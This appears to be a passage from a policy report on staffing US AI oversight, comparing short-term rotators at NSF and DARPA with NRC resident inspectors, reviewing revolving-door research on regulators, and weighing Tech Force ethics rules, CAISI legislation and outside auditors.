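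GAO now lists both of its recommendations as implemented. NSF introduced a staffing tool across the agency in 2020 and began asking its directorates about their ratio of rotators to permanent staff. GAO accepted Freyman's study as the evaluation. The study found that rotators were coming from more states and a wider range of institutions. The number of states with no rotators at NSF fell from 11 in 2016 to six in 2020.

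These are reasonable goals for an agency that serves universities across the country. But the study did not test whether rotators choose better research than career staff, or whether programs suffer when rotators leave. NSF has operated with rotators for decades, but that doesn't show it works better than it would with a mostly permanent staff.

### NSF's restructuring in 2025 and 2026

NSF's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (May 2025), a memo to staff, announced that the agency would cut its temporary workforce, which included rotators and other fixed-term employees, from 368 people to about 70. NSF planned to let most of their appointments expire and to reserve the remaining posts for rotators in key leadership jobs and for presidential priorities such as AI.

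The planned cut to rotators was 81%, while NSF's workforce as a whole shrank by 18.3% between September 2024 and October 2025, according to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026). NSF does not appear to have published how many rotators left. Still, the plan shows that the agency could remove most of them simply by letting their terms run out, even though rotators had been part of the agency for decades.

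NSF also took rotators out of supervisory posts. Under OPM guidance from 2022, borrowed staff could not supervise federal employees, but NSF had kept appointing them to such jobs. By May 2026, career employees headed seven of the eight directorates, and the eighth post was vacant. All seven had been deputy assistant directors, and their time at NSF ranged from five years to more than two decades. Because of the pairing, NSF had replacements who already knew the work, although it had not planned the pairs for that.

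The permanent staff are under pressure too. In February 2026, NSF's chief management officer said that the agency's staff of about 1,300 was "too low" and that it wanted to hire more. Two months later, Zhang (2026) reported that the administration had asked for a 54% cut to NSF's funding, along with other proposals that Congress had rejected the year before. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* would also close the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, which Freyman now heads, and move its staff elsewhere in the agency.

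NSF still invites scientists to apply through its Rotator Program, but rotators now have a smaller role. DARPA does not appear to have made a similar change, and it still advertises short terms as a strength.

### Conditions that make rotation work

The clearest similarity between DARPA and NSF is that both have a permanent core of staff. DARPA's core is mostly support staff, while NSF's also includes scientists who can do the same job as the rotators. NSF's is the better model for AI oversight because a contracting officer can maintain a program's records but can't tell whether an AI developer has tested its model properly.

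Both agencies also replace their experts gradually. If 100 program managers serve four years and start at different times, about 25 leave every year and the other 75 can help the newcomers. If NSF's 178 rotating program directors in 2016 stayed for two years on average, about 89 would have left each year, or 18% of all its program directors. To match this, an agency that relied on talent surges would have to recruit every year, including years when AI is not in the news.

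An agency that runs on rotating experts needs a budget and legal authority that continue from year to year. DARPA's hiring authority comes from a statute, and Congress has funded the agency under many presidents. NSF has a similar legal basis, but the events of 2025 suggest that this basis protects the institution better than it protects the temporary staff.

The work also has to divide into projects. A DARPA program has a goal, a budget and an expected end, so a manager can complete a large part of it in one term. An NSF program director can finish reviewing a round of proposals in months, and someone else can handle the next. Parts of AI oversight fit this pattern. A visiting chemist could spend two years building a test of whether models help people make chemical weapons, then leave it for permanent staff to run and update.

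These conditions come from only two agencies, and both met all of them for most of their history. Their records can't show which conditions are essential, or whether an agency could make up for a missing one.

### Why oversight is different

A new program manager who disagrees with a predecessor can help research by ending a weak project or funding an idea the predecessor overlooked. A rejected scientist can usually apply again or look for money elsewhere. An overseer has much less freedom to change course. If two AI developers present similar safety evidence and get different answers because the evaluator has changed, the second has reason to complain. American courts can overturn agency decisions they find arbitrary, and they expect an agency that changes its policy to give good reasons.

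Overseers also need to remember what each company has done. If a developer promises to fix a weakness in its safeguards and a similar one appears in a model two years later, someone who handled the first case may recognize it immediately. A successor would have to find the promise in the files and work out whether the company kept it. DARPA managers also benefit from knowing a research team's history, but their contractors have a reason to cooperate because they usually want the next contract. A company under investigation may have reasons to withhold information.

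An oversight decision may also end up in court long after the evaluator who worked on it has left. Former officials can still testify, but the agency needs current staff who understand the evidence well enough to answer the company's experts and run new tests if the court asks for them. If Congress gave CAISI the power to impose penalties, the center would need more experienced permanent staff than it needs now.

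Rotators take what they learn at an agency back to their home institutions. Scientists with a former NSF rotator as a colleague raise considerably more research money than similar scientists without one, apparently because the rotator helps them develop ideas and explains how the process works. Spreading this knowledge is useful for a research funder, but an evaluator who took the same kind of knowledge to an AI company could help it make safer models or help it pass tests without making them safer.

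### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, rotates its experts but keeps them in government. It began stationing resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It has traditionally assigned at least two inspectors to each operating site. The inspectors watch work in the control room, check equipment and maintenance, and read the plant's records of problems.

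The NRC has long limited how many years inspectors can spend at one site, usually to seven, to keep them from becoming too close to the people they inspect. An inspector who reaches the limit normally moves to another plant or another job in the agency. They take their skill in spotting poor maintenance with them, while knowledge of the old plant remains in inspection reports and with the colleague who stays. The NRC can later ask the inspector about an old finding or send them back as a witness. When a DARPA manager leaves, by contrast, the agency loses both their general skill and their knowledge of particular programs.

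Career inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over several years while NRC inspectors were stationed at the plant. The agency had kept its staff and records, but its own review concluded that it had failed to follow up properly on experience with similar leaks elsewhere.

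The NRC's model would also be hard to copy without its legal powers. Plants need a license to operate and have to let inspectors in, while CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. But the staffing idea could work on a small scale. A few career evaluators at CAISI could each concentrate on one developer for several years and then move to another. Over time, the center would have staff who had examined several companies' models and could compare the companies' methods.

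## How the next job affects what short-term officials learn and enforce

A nuclear inspector who leaves a plant usually moves to another government job. A technologist on a two-year appointment may move to a company that the government oversees. Knowing this from the start could affect which skills the technologist chooses to learn and how strictly they judge a company that might soon hire them.

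### A model of why officials become experts

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, used game theory to work out when officials will make the effort to become experts. Their model concerns knowledge that is useful mainly in one government job, such as how an agency keeps its records or how its policies work in detail. It has two players, a legislature and an official, and two periods:

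1. The legislature decides how much discretion to give the official, meaning how far the official may depart from a standard policy.
2. The official decides whether to become an expert, which takes effort. An expert knows how a policy will turn out, while a non-expert has to guess.
3. The official sets policy within the permitted range.
4. The official either leaves for a better-paid job or tries to stay. An official who tries to stay succeeds with probability p, which measures job security.
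5. If the official stays, the legislature sets a new level of discretion, knowing whether the official is an expert, and the official sets policy again.

Some officials, whom Gailmard and Patty call zealots, care about the results of policy. The rest, the slackers, care only about pay. Slackers never become experts, because the outside job pays better and the expertise doesn't raise that pay. A zealot might. In the simplest case, where any successor would almost certainly be a slacker, a zealot becomes an expert only if

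b₁ + p(b₂ − s) > c.

Here b₁ is what the zealot gains from making informed decisions in the first period, b₂ is the gain from staying on as an expert instead of leaving the decisions to an uninformed successor, s is the pay the zealot gives up by staying, and c is the burden of becoming an expert. Suppose c is 10, b₁ is 6, b₂ is 9 and s is 2. A zealot who is certain to leave would gain only 6 from becoming an expert, which is less than the burden of 10. Becoming an expert is worthwhile only if the chance of staying is above 57%.

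Discretion matters as much as job security. Officials without discretion can't act on what they learn, so b₁ and b₂ are both zero and nobody becomes an expert, even if their jobs are secure.

Gailmard and Patty assume that expertise takes too much effort to be worth acquiring for a single period. Their model's prediction that short-term staff won't learn follows directly from this assumption, so the model doesn't prove it. Their more interesting result is that officials need both job security and discretion to have reason to acquire expertise.

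The model also implies that expert officials won't be neutral. The officials who become experts and stay are the ones who care about policy, and they use their discretion to pursue their own preferences. In AI oversight, the people willing to turn down a company's salary for a government career may be those with the strongest views about AI. A new administration might hesitate to give them both secure jobs and wide discretion.

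### What short-term AI recruits have reason to learn

For Tech Force fellows and others on fixed-term appointments, p is low. The model therefore predicts that they will put little effort into learning things useful only inside the agency, such as who can demand a company's documents, how to keep test records so a court will accept them, or why the agency abandoned an earlier test. They have a similarly weak incentive to write good handover notes, which take their time and mostly help their successors.

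The chance of a permanent job may affect fellows long before their terms end. Fellows who expect to stay have a reason, from the first month, to learn how the agency works. If they hear about a permanent opening only in the last month, most of the time for that learning has passed.

The prediction may not hold for much of an AI evaluator's work. Gailmard and Patty note that their argument doesn't apply to portable skills, because other employers pay for those. AI companies test their own models and need people who can design evaluations, analyze the results and get past a model's safeguards. A fellow who plans to join one of them has a strong reason to learn these skills. Fellows may therefore be better at finding a problem in a model than at getting the government to act on it.

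Gailmard and Patty also allow for officials who use their experience to get lucrative private jobs, but they assume the reward is too small to turn slackers, who don't care about policy, into experts. That assumption may be wrong for AI, since a developer could pay well for someone who knows how the government tests models. Even slackers would then learn the agency's methods, but with a future employer in mind.

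### Two theories of the revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees. One theory is that officials go easy on companies that might later hire them. The other is that they are strict, because tough and skillful enforcement demonstrates their expertise to employers. Researchers have tested these theories on bank regulators, securities lawyers and patent examiners.

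Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used about 34,000 online résumés to follow the careers of current and former American bank regulators from 1988 to 2013. More regulators left for the private sector when and where enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs. The number of people joining the regulatory agencies also rose, by about six times as much.

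This fits what Lucca and colleagues call "regulatory schooling", in which people join a regulator to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. Regulators may then make rules needlessly complex, because they gain from rules that only they understand. But Lucca and colleagues compared overall flows of staff with overall enforcement, so they could not detect an examiner doing a favor for one bank. They called their evidence "admittedly naïve".

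deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, looked at individual cases. They traced the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

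Lawyers who left the SEC for firms that often defended clients against it had been tougher enforcers. A move from the middle of the range of specialization in this defense work to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of leniency, but only on some of the measures.

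These results cover only cases that the SEC chose to bring. A lawyer could do a future employer's client a much bigger favor by dropping an investigation, but the SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but never charged. The watchdog group POGO objected in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that studies like this may miss subtle effects. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) considered the research inconclusive on whether the revolving door had weakened SEC enforcement.

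### Evidence from patent examiners

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where researchers can link each decision to the official who made it and the firm that benefited. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) covers more than a million patent applications. According to the law firm Boult, the data included over 10,000 examiners, about 1,000 of whom left for law firms that handle patents.

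Those examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical field, so examiners could not pick strong applications from their favorite firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared how the same examiner treated different firms, so greater generosity to everyone among the examiners who left does not explain the difference.

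An examiner might still favor a firm for some other reason and then take a job there because of the good relationship. To check this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that might have hired the examiner but didn't. Examiners granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer. They also favored firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring.

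The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, and citations are a common measure of a patent's quality. An examiner may grant such patents to avoid annoying a possible employer, even without an explicit deal.

The difference between the lawyers and the examiners probably largely reflects what their future employers value. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who can fight a hard case, and an SEC lawyer can show that ability by winning against the firm's clients. A patent firm, by contrast, benefits directly when an examiner grants its clients' applications. In an article for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann suggested that examiners can still show their skill while granting a patent, much as an academic reviewer can describe a paper's weaknesses cleverly and then recommend publishing it.

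AI evaluators both look for flaws in models and judge how much those flaws matter. If an evaluator finds a way past a model's safeguards before release, the company can fix it, and the evaluator has shown a skill the company would pay for. But when the evaluator must decide whether a safety report is good enough, or whether a worrying result should delay a release, a strict answer costs the company money. So evaluators who hope to work for AI companies might search hard for flaws but judge them leniently.

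The patent examiners also resemble short-term recruits in some ways. Those who moved to law firms typically left after only a few years, and their supervisors had little time to check their decisions. But AI evaluators have far fewer possible employers. Nearly every company where they could keep working on frontier models is one whose models they may have tested.

This kind of bias would be very hard to detect in a small testing body. Suppose evaluators normally accept 70% of developers' safety claims, and those who later join the developer accept 15% more, or 80.5%. A study would need about 260 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual significance level. CAISI's 2026 budget supports a few dozen staff at most, so it might take many years to produce that many decisions.

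### The Tech Force's partner companies

When the Tech Force began, OPM named 29 partner companies, including four of the five developers with CAISI testing agreements (counting Google's public-sector business as Google). The fifth, Anthropic, was not on the list. Partners can train and mentor fellows, nominate their own employees, and commit to considering fellows for jobs afterward, according to LawAI. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that the partners have not promised to hire anyone, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches Tech Force to recruit technologists to government*.

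Few Tech Force recruits seem likely to test frontier models, so the larger risk for now is in choosing and checking the AI that agencies buy. Many of the likely vendors are partner companies, and a fellow who hopes to work for one has a reason to be less critical of its products.

The managers have closer ties to the companies. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reported that the program was recruiting more than 100 managers from its partner companies. These managers can take unpaid leave to lead teams of mostly early-career staff, then return to their companies. Some fellows may therefore report to a manager from a company where they would like to work.

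The Defense Department's talent exchange with companies has tighter limits. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021), people on loan from companies may not see nonpublic information of business value. They also may not supervise the department's employees or do work reserved for government officials unless the secretary asks them to.

### Pay from a former employer

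Technology companies often pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which vest, or turn into shares, in stages over several years. Employees who leave usually lose their unvested units. An employee with $600,000 of units vesting over three years would receive $200,000 worth each year, as much as the highest Tech Force salary. OPM said that nearly anyone it would recruit from industry had substantial deferred pay of this sort, and that making them give it up would be "unworkable".

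The obstacle was section 209 of the federal criminal code, which bars officials from taking outside pay for their government work. In *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that shares can generally keep vesting while an employee is on leave for the Tech Force. The employee earned them through earlier work for the company, so they aren't pay for working in government. An OPM adviser wrote in a blog post quoted by MeriTalk that the opinion is binding across the executive branch.

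As a condition, the lawyers advised that a company make any discretionary stock award before it decides whom to nominate, so that the award can't be a reward for joining the government. They also said that employees on government leave should not get better benefits than colleagues who take leave for other jobs. The opinion assumed a large, publicly traded company with a diversified business, and it did not cover top executives or start-ups. It may therefore fit Microsoft better than a company that depends on a single family of AI models.

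### Conflicts of interest and the gaps in the rules

Section 209 concerns the source of an official's pay, while section 208 limits what the official can work on. According to the National Academies, section 208 bars federal employees from taking a substantial part in any matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a close relative or prospective employer. An agency can waive the rule in some cases. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) covers seeking and negotiating for future jobs, as well as deferred pay.

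A manager on leave from an AI company would have to stay out of any decision about that company. OPM told the Justice Department to assume such recusals would happen, so its lawyers did not examine how well they would work. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW he doubted that people who held AI stock could advise the government on AI without constant supervision by ethics lawyers.

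Staying out of such decisions is especially hard in a field with so few companies. An evaluator with shares in one developer could gain if a rival's model failed a safety test, and a new test required for every frontier model would also affect the company whose shares the evaluator holds. Whether section 208 applies depends on how direct and predictable the effect is, and LawAI expects that agencies' ethics offices will have to decide case by case. A strict reading might bar the evaluator from most of the job.

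The rules are weaker for fellows who have no company ties yet but hope to get a job in the industry. Section 208 covers a prospective employer once the official is negotiating with it, and the ethics rules extend this to earlier steps, such as sending an application, but neither applies to a fellow who only hopes to be hired. A fellow could finish assessing a company's product in May and apply to work there in June. Patent examiners' leniency toward firms that never hired them suggests that this gap matters.

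After officials leave, federal law permanently bars them from representing a company before the government on a specific case in which they played a substantial part. Senior officials face a one-year ban on contacting their old agency for a client, but fellows at GS-14 normally rank too low for the ban to apply. Neither rule stops a former official from advising a company privately. For one year, procurement officials can't take pay from contractors whose work they approved or oversaw, according to *Mitigating contractor risks from hiring federal employees on deferred resignation*, but a fellow who only gave technical advice on a purchase might not count as a procurement official.

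### The case for hiring from industry

People who have built AI models know where problems tend to go unnoticed, which shortcuts companies take under pressure, and which statements in a safety report need closer examination. Few people have learned this any other way. If the government refused to hire from the main developers, or barred its evaluators from ever working for them, it might have nobody qualified to check their claims.

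Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they had regulated. PBS contrasted her view with that of Amit Seru, a researcher who studied bank regulators and doubted that the revolving door itself caused ineffective regulation. His study with Lucca and Trebbi found that regulatory agencies already had trouble keeping staff. About 88% of staff who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. People with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. A ban would make these jobs even less attractive unless the government offered something in return, such as higher pay.

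Tabakovic and Wollmann also warned that their results do not prove that the government should restrict where officials work next. Restrictions could discourage talented people from joining the patent office. The prospect of a good private job may also make examiners work harder, and the researchers could not weigh that benefit against the harm from leniency.

Industry experience alone doesn't seem to make regulators lenient. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers. But this offers little reassurance about managers who still work for an AI company, own a growing number of its shares and expect to go back. Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, told Nextgov/FCW that if the government wants such people,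 they should leave their companies first. This would remove the most obvious conflict while still letting the government hire from industry. But recruits would lose their unvested shares and have no guaranteed job to return to, so the government would probably attract fewer of them.

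## Ways to turn a surge into permanent capacity

The first Tech Force terms end in May 2028. Fellows who want to stay in government will then need permanent jobs, which agencies will have to create and fund well before that date.

### An easier move into career posts

Tech Force fellows normally have to compete with the public for a career post because their appointments are outside the competitive service. Noncompetitive eligibility would let an agency hire a qualified former fellow without advertising the post or comparing the fellow with other applicants. LawAI suggests that the White House grant this eligibility, by executive order, to everyone who successfully completes the program.

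Alumni of the Peace Corps, the Fulbright scholarship and AmeriCorps VISTA, a national service program, commonly receive noncompetitive eligibility for federal jobs. It usually lasts one to three years, though the White House can set any period. LawAI sees an advantage in three years because fellows could work outside government for a while and still return easily.

The order would help people who want to stay but might accept another offer during a hiring process that averages about 100 days. If it raised the conversion rate by ten percentage points, another 50 people from a cohort of 500 would stay. Nobody appears to have measured how much difference the status makes on its own, and LawAI supports the idea with precedents rather than results. Issuing the order would cost almost nothing, but it wouldn't create a vacancy or pay a salary. Any agency could hire the fellow, so CAISI might train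 an evaluator and lose that person to a department that wanted a programmer.

The main objection to noncompetitive eligibility is fairness, since open competition gives everyone a chance at a public job and lets agencies apply veterans' preference. Most fellows will have entered the Tech Force through public competition. But partner companies' nominees apply through announcements that don't appear in public USAJOBS searches, according to the Department of Commerce's *HR Bulletin FY26 274* (2026). With noncompetitive eligibility, a nominee could get a permanent job without ever competing openly for a government post. The White House could avoid this by limiting eligibility to fellows who applied through the public announcements.

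Congress could create a similar route by law. In November, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a House bill that would give federal technology fellows a faster path to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). A law would be harder for a future president to cancel than an executive order, but it would take longer to pass. The bill will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, Walkinshaw could reintroduce it in a House that his party controls, with 16 months left before the first fellows finish.

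The Tech Force's leaders don't treat retention as the goal. Kupor wants a "fluid career track" between government and industry, and Arun Gupta, who heads a foundation that helped start the program, said "we celebrate both options" about staying and leaving, according to GovCIO Media's *OPM Extends Tech Force Deadline as Program Tests New Federal Hiring Model*. That attitude makes sense for a software project that will be finished in two years, but less so for AI oversight, because an agency that shares it has little reason to set aside permanent posts.

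### Permanent posts and higher pay

A small permanent core of evaluators could maintain an agency's tests, remember what each developer has promised and train new recruits. Former fellows could fill some of the posts. The difficulty is paying enough to keep people AI companies also want to hire.

In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act. The bill would have let CAISI hire "critical technical experts" and pay them more than the main federal pay scale allows, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Paying 20 experts an extra $50,000 each would cost $1 million a year before benefits, a tenth of CAISI's 2026 appropriation. Without a larger budget, the center would have to give up two or three other employees to pay for it.

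Even with the raise, evaluators would probably earn much less than they could at a leading AI company. The raise would mostly attract people who want to work in government but can't accept the current pay gap. CAISI might also draw some evaluators from the Energy Department or the National Security Agency, which would strengthen the center without giving the government any more experts.

OPM's current targets reward agencies more for hiring people than for keeping them. In August 2026, OPM set a governmentwide goal that early-career workers make up at least 33% of external hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). An agency could meet this goal every year by replacing departing fellows with new ones, even if its permanent technical staff stayed the same size or shrank.

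Rehiring experienced people may be faster than training new ones. When the Tech Force began, Walkinshaw said that repairing the damage from earlier departures would take "far more than a handful of new hires" (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw's *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration’s Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent*). On December 4, 2026, he announced a separate bill to speed up the rehiring of IT experts the State Department had cut and require a long-term plan for keeping such staff (release carried by Targeted News Service). Former employees already know the department's systems, but many will have settled into other jobs, and some may not trust the government to keep them this time.

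### Handing over the work

Someone in each agency has to plan for a fellow's departure. LawAI recommends that each agency have a high-ranking "Tech Force Director", an idea from the Federation of American Scientists' proposals for the Presidential Management Fellows. The director would match recruits to the agency's needs and help administer the program. The director could also decide, months before a fellow leaves, who will take over the work and whether the agency needs a permanent post for it.

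A director could also connect the fellows to the rest of the agency. Tech Force teams report directly to the agency's head, which LawAI warns could make them insular. The position would cost each agency one senior salary. Without control over budgets or hiring, though, a director could do little more than ask other managers for help. A career official would suit the job better than a political appointee, who would probably leave when the administration changed.

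Outgoing staff should also overlap with their successors, so that newcomers can learn the judgment that documents don't convey. DARPA's managers can hand over unfinished programs partly because career staff and contractors stay behind, but a small testing team may have nobody who stays. If each fellow on a two-year term overlapped with a successor for three months, the salary bill would rise by about an eighth, or $37,500 per handover at a salary of $150,000 a year.

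The overlap also requires early recruiting. The Tech Force's first fellow started work almost five months after the program launched, and most recruits started later. To have successors in place three months before the first terms end in May 2028, agencies would have to start recruiting by about September 2027. They would also have to find money to pay two people for the same job during the overlap.

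Another way to preserve expertise is to teach it to permanent government employees. LawAI proposes sending some of them to the Tech Force's partner companies for one or two years, while those companies send people to government. Other science and technology programs have done this. The companies might agree because they would lose some of their own staff for similar periods. LawAI also suggests opening the partners' technical training to federal employees outside the Tech Force.

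A career evaluator who spent a year at an AI developer would learn how it builds and tests models. The evaluator might also make friends there, or take a job and not return. An agency could require participants to come back for a set period, as CyberCorps does with its scholarship holders. It could also keep them out of decisions about their host company, but there are so few developers that this would rule out much of the work.

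### Writing CAISI into law

An executive order can make a program permanent without protecting its staff from dismissal. President Obama used one in 2015 to make the Presidential Innovation Fellows program permanent, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. The Trump administration dismissed some of the fellows in February 2025. GSA announced 17 new fellows in 2026, including two at NIST, so the program survived but had to rebuild part of its staff.

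A statute would give CAISI a firmer basis. The most modest proposal is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June. It would write CAISI's existing work into law and authorize $20 million a year, Transformer reported. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule limited the amount. The bill would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it further powers. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, expected the bill to let the center do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

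The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029, plus fees from developers and auditors. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the bill's sponsors compared this with CAISI's current $15 million. Under IFP's cost model, $20 million would support about 44 employees and $100 million about 220. But an authorization only permits Congress to provide money, and the center could not have used it to hire anyone until a separate appropriations law provided the funds.

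The draft would also have ended CAISI's authority three years after enactment, Roll Call reported. An evaluator hired for four years in the center's first week would have had a contract that outlasted the center's authority by a year. Such a limit forces Congress to review whether the law works, which is useful when the technology changes so fast, but it also gives candidates another reason to choose a company job. The draft took its text establishing the center from an earlier bipartisan bill under which the commerce secretary would appoint the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). So a statute of this kind might preserve the center without preventing another removal like that of Collin Burns after four days.

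The draft stalled over a dispute unrelated to staffing. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state AI laws.

Three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), with dates from the sponsors' announcements.

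| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Who would test models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Independent verification organizations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft released December 2 | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding safety standards |

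Hashim and colleagues mention no hiring or pay provisions in any of the three bills, but the bills imply very different staffs. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them. If six evaluators worked at each of five developers, the government would need 30, almost as many people as CAISI's entire 2026 funding could support. In IFP's model, they would cost about $13.6 million a year, not counting CAISI staff who set standards or examine foreign models.

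The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans involved in AI research. To enforce these requirements, CAISI's staff would have to measure progress inside a company and understand how its researchers use AI. Few programmers on a first government appointment could do that well.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, made a similar point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) about a proposal to require testing of models before release. It argued that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. If the staff fell behind, officials would have to either delay a release they had no evidence against or approve a model they had not properly examined.

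Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, which Hashim called "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI. The delay would at least give the government time to hire. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most measures would take effect in July 2028, two months after the first Tech Force terms end. Some departing fellows could then become evaluators, if they had learned to test models and the agency had money for the posts. The sponsors still have time to add pay and hiring powers to the bill. They were asking experts for comments in November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

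### Relying on experts outside government

Governments can also leave much of the testing to outside organizations, whose staff don't lose their jobs when the president changes. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's SI Force has told developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

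Some evaluators already work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It compared the six to the examiners regulators station at banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

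These arrangements could preserve knowledge that a government team built on short appointments would lose. An evaluator who stays at METR for years can compare a company's latest model with its earlier ones, whoever is president. The public also pays little, since the companies provide the access. But METR depends on Anthropic to grant it access, whereas a bank can't shut out its examiner, who works for a regulator with legal powers. In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow, and asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, also called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies.

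Supporters of outside testing expect competition to improve it. Andrew Freedman, who heads the organization Fathom, endorsed the FRONTIER Act and argued for a competitive market of verifiers whom the government holds accountable for results, according to Capitol Releases. But auditors who compete for developers' business may try to win it by being lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that because there are only about five frontier developers, having the government do the testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry. Experts are also scarce. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could affect what the public knows about two of the leading developers.

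A government without its own experts could check that an audit took place, that the auditor had no financial tie to the developer and that the report covered the required subjects. But it could not tell whether the auditor had tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. If two auditors disagreed, officials would have to choose by reputation or accept the developer's preferred answer, much as Login.gov's customers accepted GSA's word.

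Financial regulators can rely on outside accountants instead of repeating all the work themselves, partly because accountants follow detailed common standards. AI evaluation has fewer settled methods, so the government needs people who can judge whether an unfamiliar method is sound.

A government might need only a few experts to check outside auditors, because they could repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests. Suppose that 20% of an auditor's tests have serious flaws. If government experts repeated ten of them and recognized every flaw, they would have an 89% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If they recognized only half the flaws, the chance would fall to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and if they recognized none, it would be zero. Outside auditors can therefore reduce the number of experts a government needs, but they can't replace all of them. The sample would also have to include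 tests that found nothing alarming, because a weak auditor could have missed a danger in those.

### What a program should record

Most earlier programs counted how many people they recruited and how many clients were satisfied, so it is hard to tell which of these arrangements worked. To measure the capacity that remains after it ends, a program should start keeping records when its first recruits arrive.

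The program should record every participant's employer, appointment type and main duties at the end of the term, one year later and five years later, including for those who leave early. OPM can find most federal jobs in personnel records, which would avoid the low response rates that weakened the CyberCorps surveys. For people outside government, the program would need contact details and permission to follow up, which are easiest to obtain on the first day.

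OPM could also estimate how many Tech Force fellows would have worked in government anyway by tracking both the fellows and the candidates who passed the screening but never received an offer. Agencies presumably choose the candidates they like best, so OPM would have to account for differences between the two groups, as Linos and colleagues did.

The useful records for a tool are which teams ran it in the past three months, who made the latest changes and whether any of those people were permanent staff. An AI test also needs a check that it can still tell stronger models from weaker ones.

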